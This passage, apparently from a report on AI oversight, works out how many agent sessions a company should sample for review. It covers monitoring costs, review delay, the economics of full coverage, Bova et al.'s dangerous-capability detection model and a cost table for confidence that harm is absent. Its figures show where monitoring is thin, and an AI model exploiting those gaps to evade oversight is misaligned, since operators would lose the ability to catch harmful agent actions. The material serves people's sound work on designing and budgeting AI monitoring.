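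A simpler version works for agents. Suppose that a company runs M sessions a month and examines N of them. The average number of harmful sessions up to and including the first one found is then M/(NS), as in the early-detection example. Let i be the chance that a new fault arrives in a month, H the damage from each harmful session, and k the cost of examining a session. If the company fixes each fault as soon as it confirms a case, the expected monthly cost is

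kN + iHM / (NS)

The first term is the cost of monitoring and the second is the harm before discovery. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

N = √(iHM / (kS))

A company with ten million sessions a month, a 5% monthly chance of a new fault and $10,000 of damage per harmful session would do best to sample about 180,000 sessions a month, again assuming that review catches 70% of harmful sessions and costs $0.22 per session. Each month it would spend about $40,000 on monitoring and expect $40,000 of harm. This sample would give only 72% confidence each month at a design prevalence of one in 100,000, so a company that insisted on 95% every month would spend more than early detection alone justifies.

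The best sample size grows with the square root of the damage, so an error in the damage estimate changes it fairly little. If the damage is four times as high as the company assumed, the best sample is only twice as large. Examining half or twice the best number raises the total cost by 25%.

Slow review can be a more expensive mistake. If a fault harms one session in 100,000, a two-week delay adds about 50 harmful sessions before the company can act. Given the 5% monthly chance of a fault, the delay causes an expected $25,000 of extra harm a month, so the company should be willing to pay up to that amount to have reviewers resolve flags immediately.

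Reading all ten million sessions would cost $2.2 million a month. Earlier discovery alone would justify this only if each harmful session did about $31 million of damage, but that calculation leaves out the value of repairing the harm in each session the monitor finds. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, confirming each case costs an average of $31,400, or about $5,400 with the automated filter described above. Reading everything is worthwhile if the company can usually undo more damage than that when it finds a case. Full coverage is therefore much easier to justify for deleted files and stolen passwords than for irreversible harm.

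All these calculations need a dollar value for harm. Apollo Research wants to show customers what its monitor is worth, but says that quantifying the cost of a particular action is complicated. A company can make a reasonable estimate for a deleted database, but a figure for a catastrophe would be little more than a guess. The company would also bear only part of the cost when its agent damages someone else's systems, so the sample size that minimises its own costs may be too small once other people's losses are counted.

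### Testing effort and dangerous capabilities

An early attempt to relate investment in AI testing to the delay before detection comes from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. Their model concerns what AI systems are capable of, not how often they cause harm in ordinary sessions. It places dangerous capabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and tracks whether testers notice when a system crosses a threshold on that scale. If the tests above the threshold have a constant detection rate k, and a system has advanced a distance z past it, the chance that testers have noticed is

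1 − e^(−kz)

In the first example, the threshold is at 5 and systems advance one level per time step. A weak testing programme takes an average of 1.5 steps to detect the crossing and has just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether. A programme with four times the detection rate takes an average of 0.5 steps and almost never misses it. The researchers suggest that, in a simple case, the detection rate would rise in proportion to spending on tests. If so, four times the spending would cut the delay by two-thirds.

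Confidence also depends on which levels of danger the budget covers. In a second example, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators could not afford tests for more advanced dangers. The weak programme now has a 40% chance of missing the crossing, compared with about 10% for the strong one. When the threshold is above the level where testing drops off, both programmes have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing, because good tests for lesser dangers do not help detect it.

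Bova and colleagues chose these numbers purely for illustration and acknowledge that real detection rates would be hard to estimate. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, which are the main expense in monitoring sessions. Their model can show how delay changes with testing effort, but a company would have to add prices and a value for harm before using the model to set a budget.

### Costs at different levels of ambition

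The final table returns to claims of absence. It assumes that the company samples at random from a very large population, and that reviewers resolve every flag, at $20 per flag, and confirm no harmful sessions. The main columns use 70% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. The last column uses the high threshold, with 40% detection and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

For a problem that affects one session in 10,000, even a small company could afford 99% confidence. At one in a million, the search costs as much as several employees, although the high threshold brings the price down to about $300,000. The sceptics are right about one in a billion, because the search would cost hundreds of millions of dollars with either threshold and few companies would have enough sessions. If the true detection probability is half the assumed one, every figure in the table doubles. If there is a 10% chance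 that the monitor can't recognise the harm at all, no amount of spending can achieve even 95% confidence.

| Design prevalence | Sessions for 95% confidence | Cost of 80% confidence | Cost of 95% confidence | Cost of 99% confidence | Cost of 95% confidence with the high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 42,800 | $5,100 | $9,400 | $14,500 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 428,000 | $51,000 | $94,000 | $145,000 | $30,000 |
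| 1 in 1 million | 4.3 million | $506,000 | $942,000 | $1.4 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 43 million | $5.1 million | $9.4 million | $14 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.3 billion | $506 million | $942 million | $1.4 billion | $300 million |
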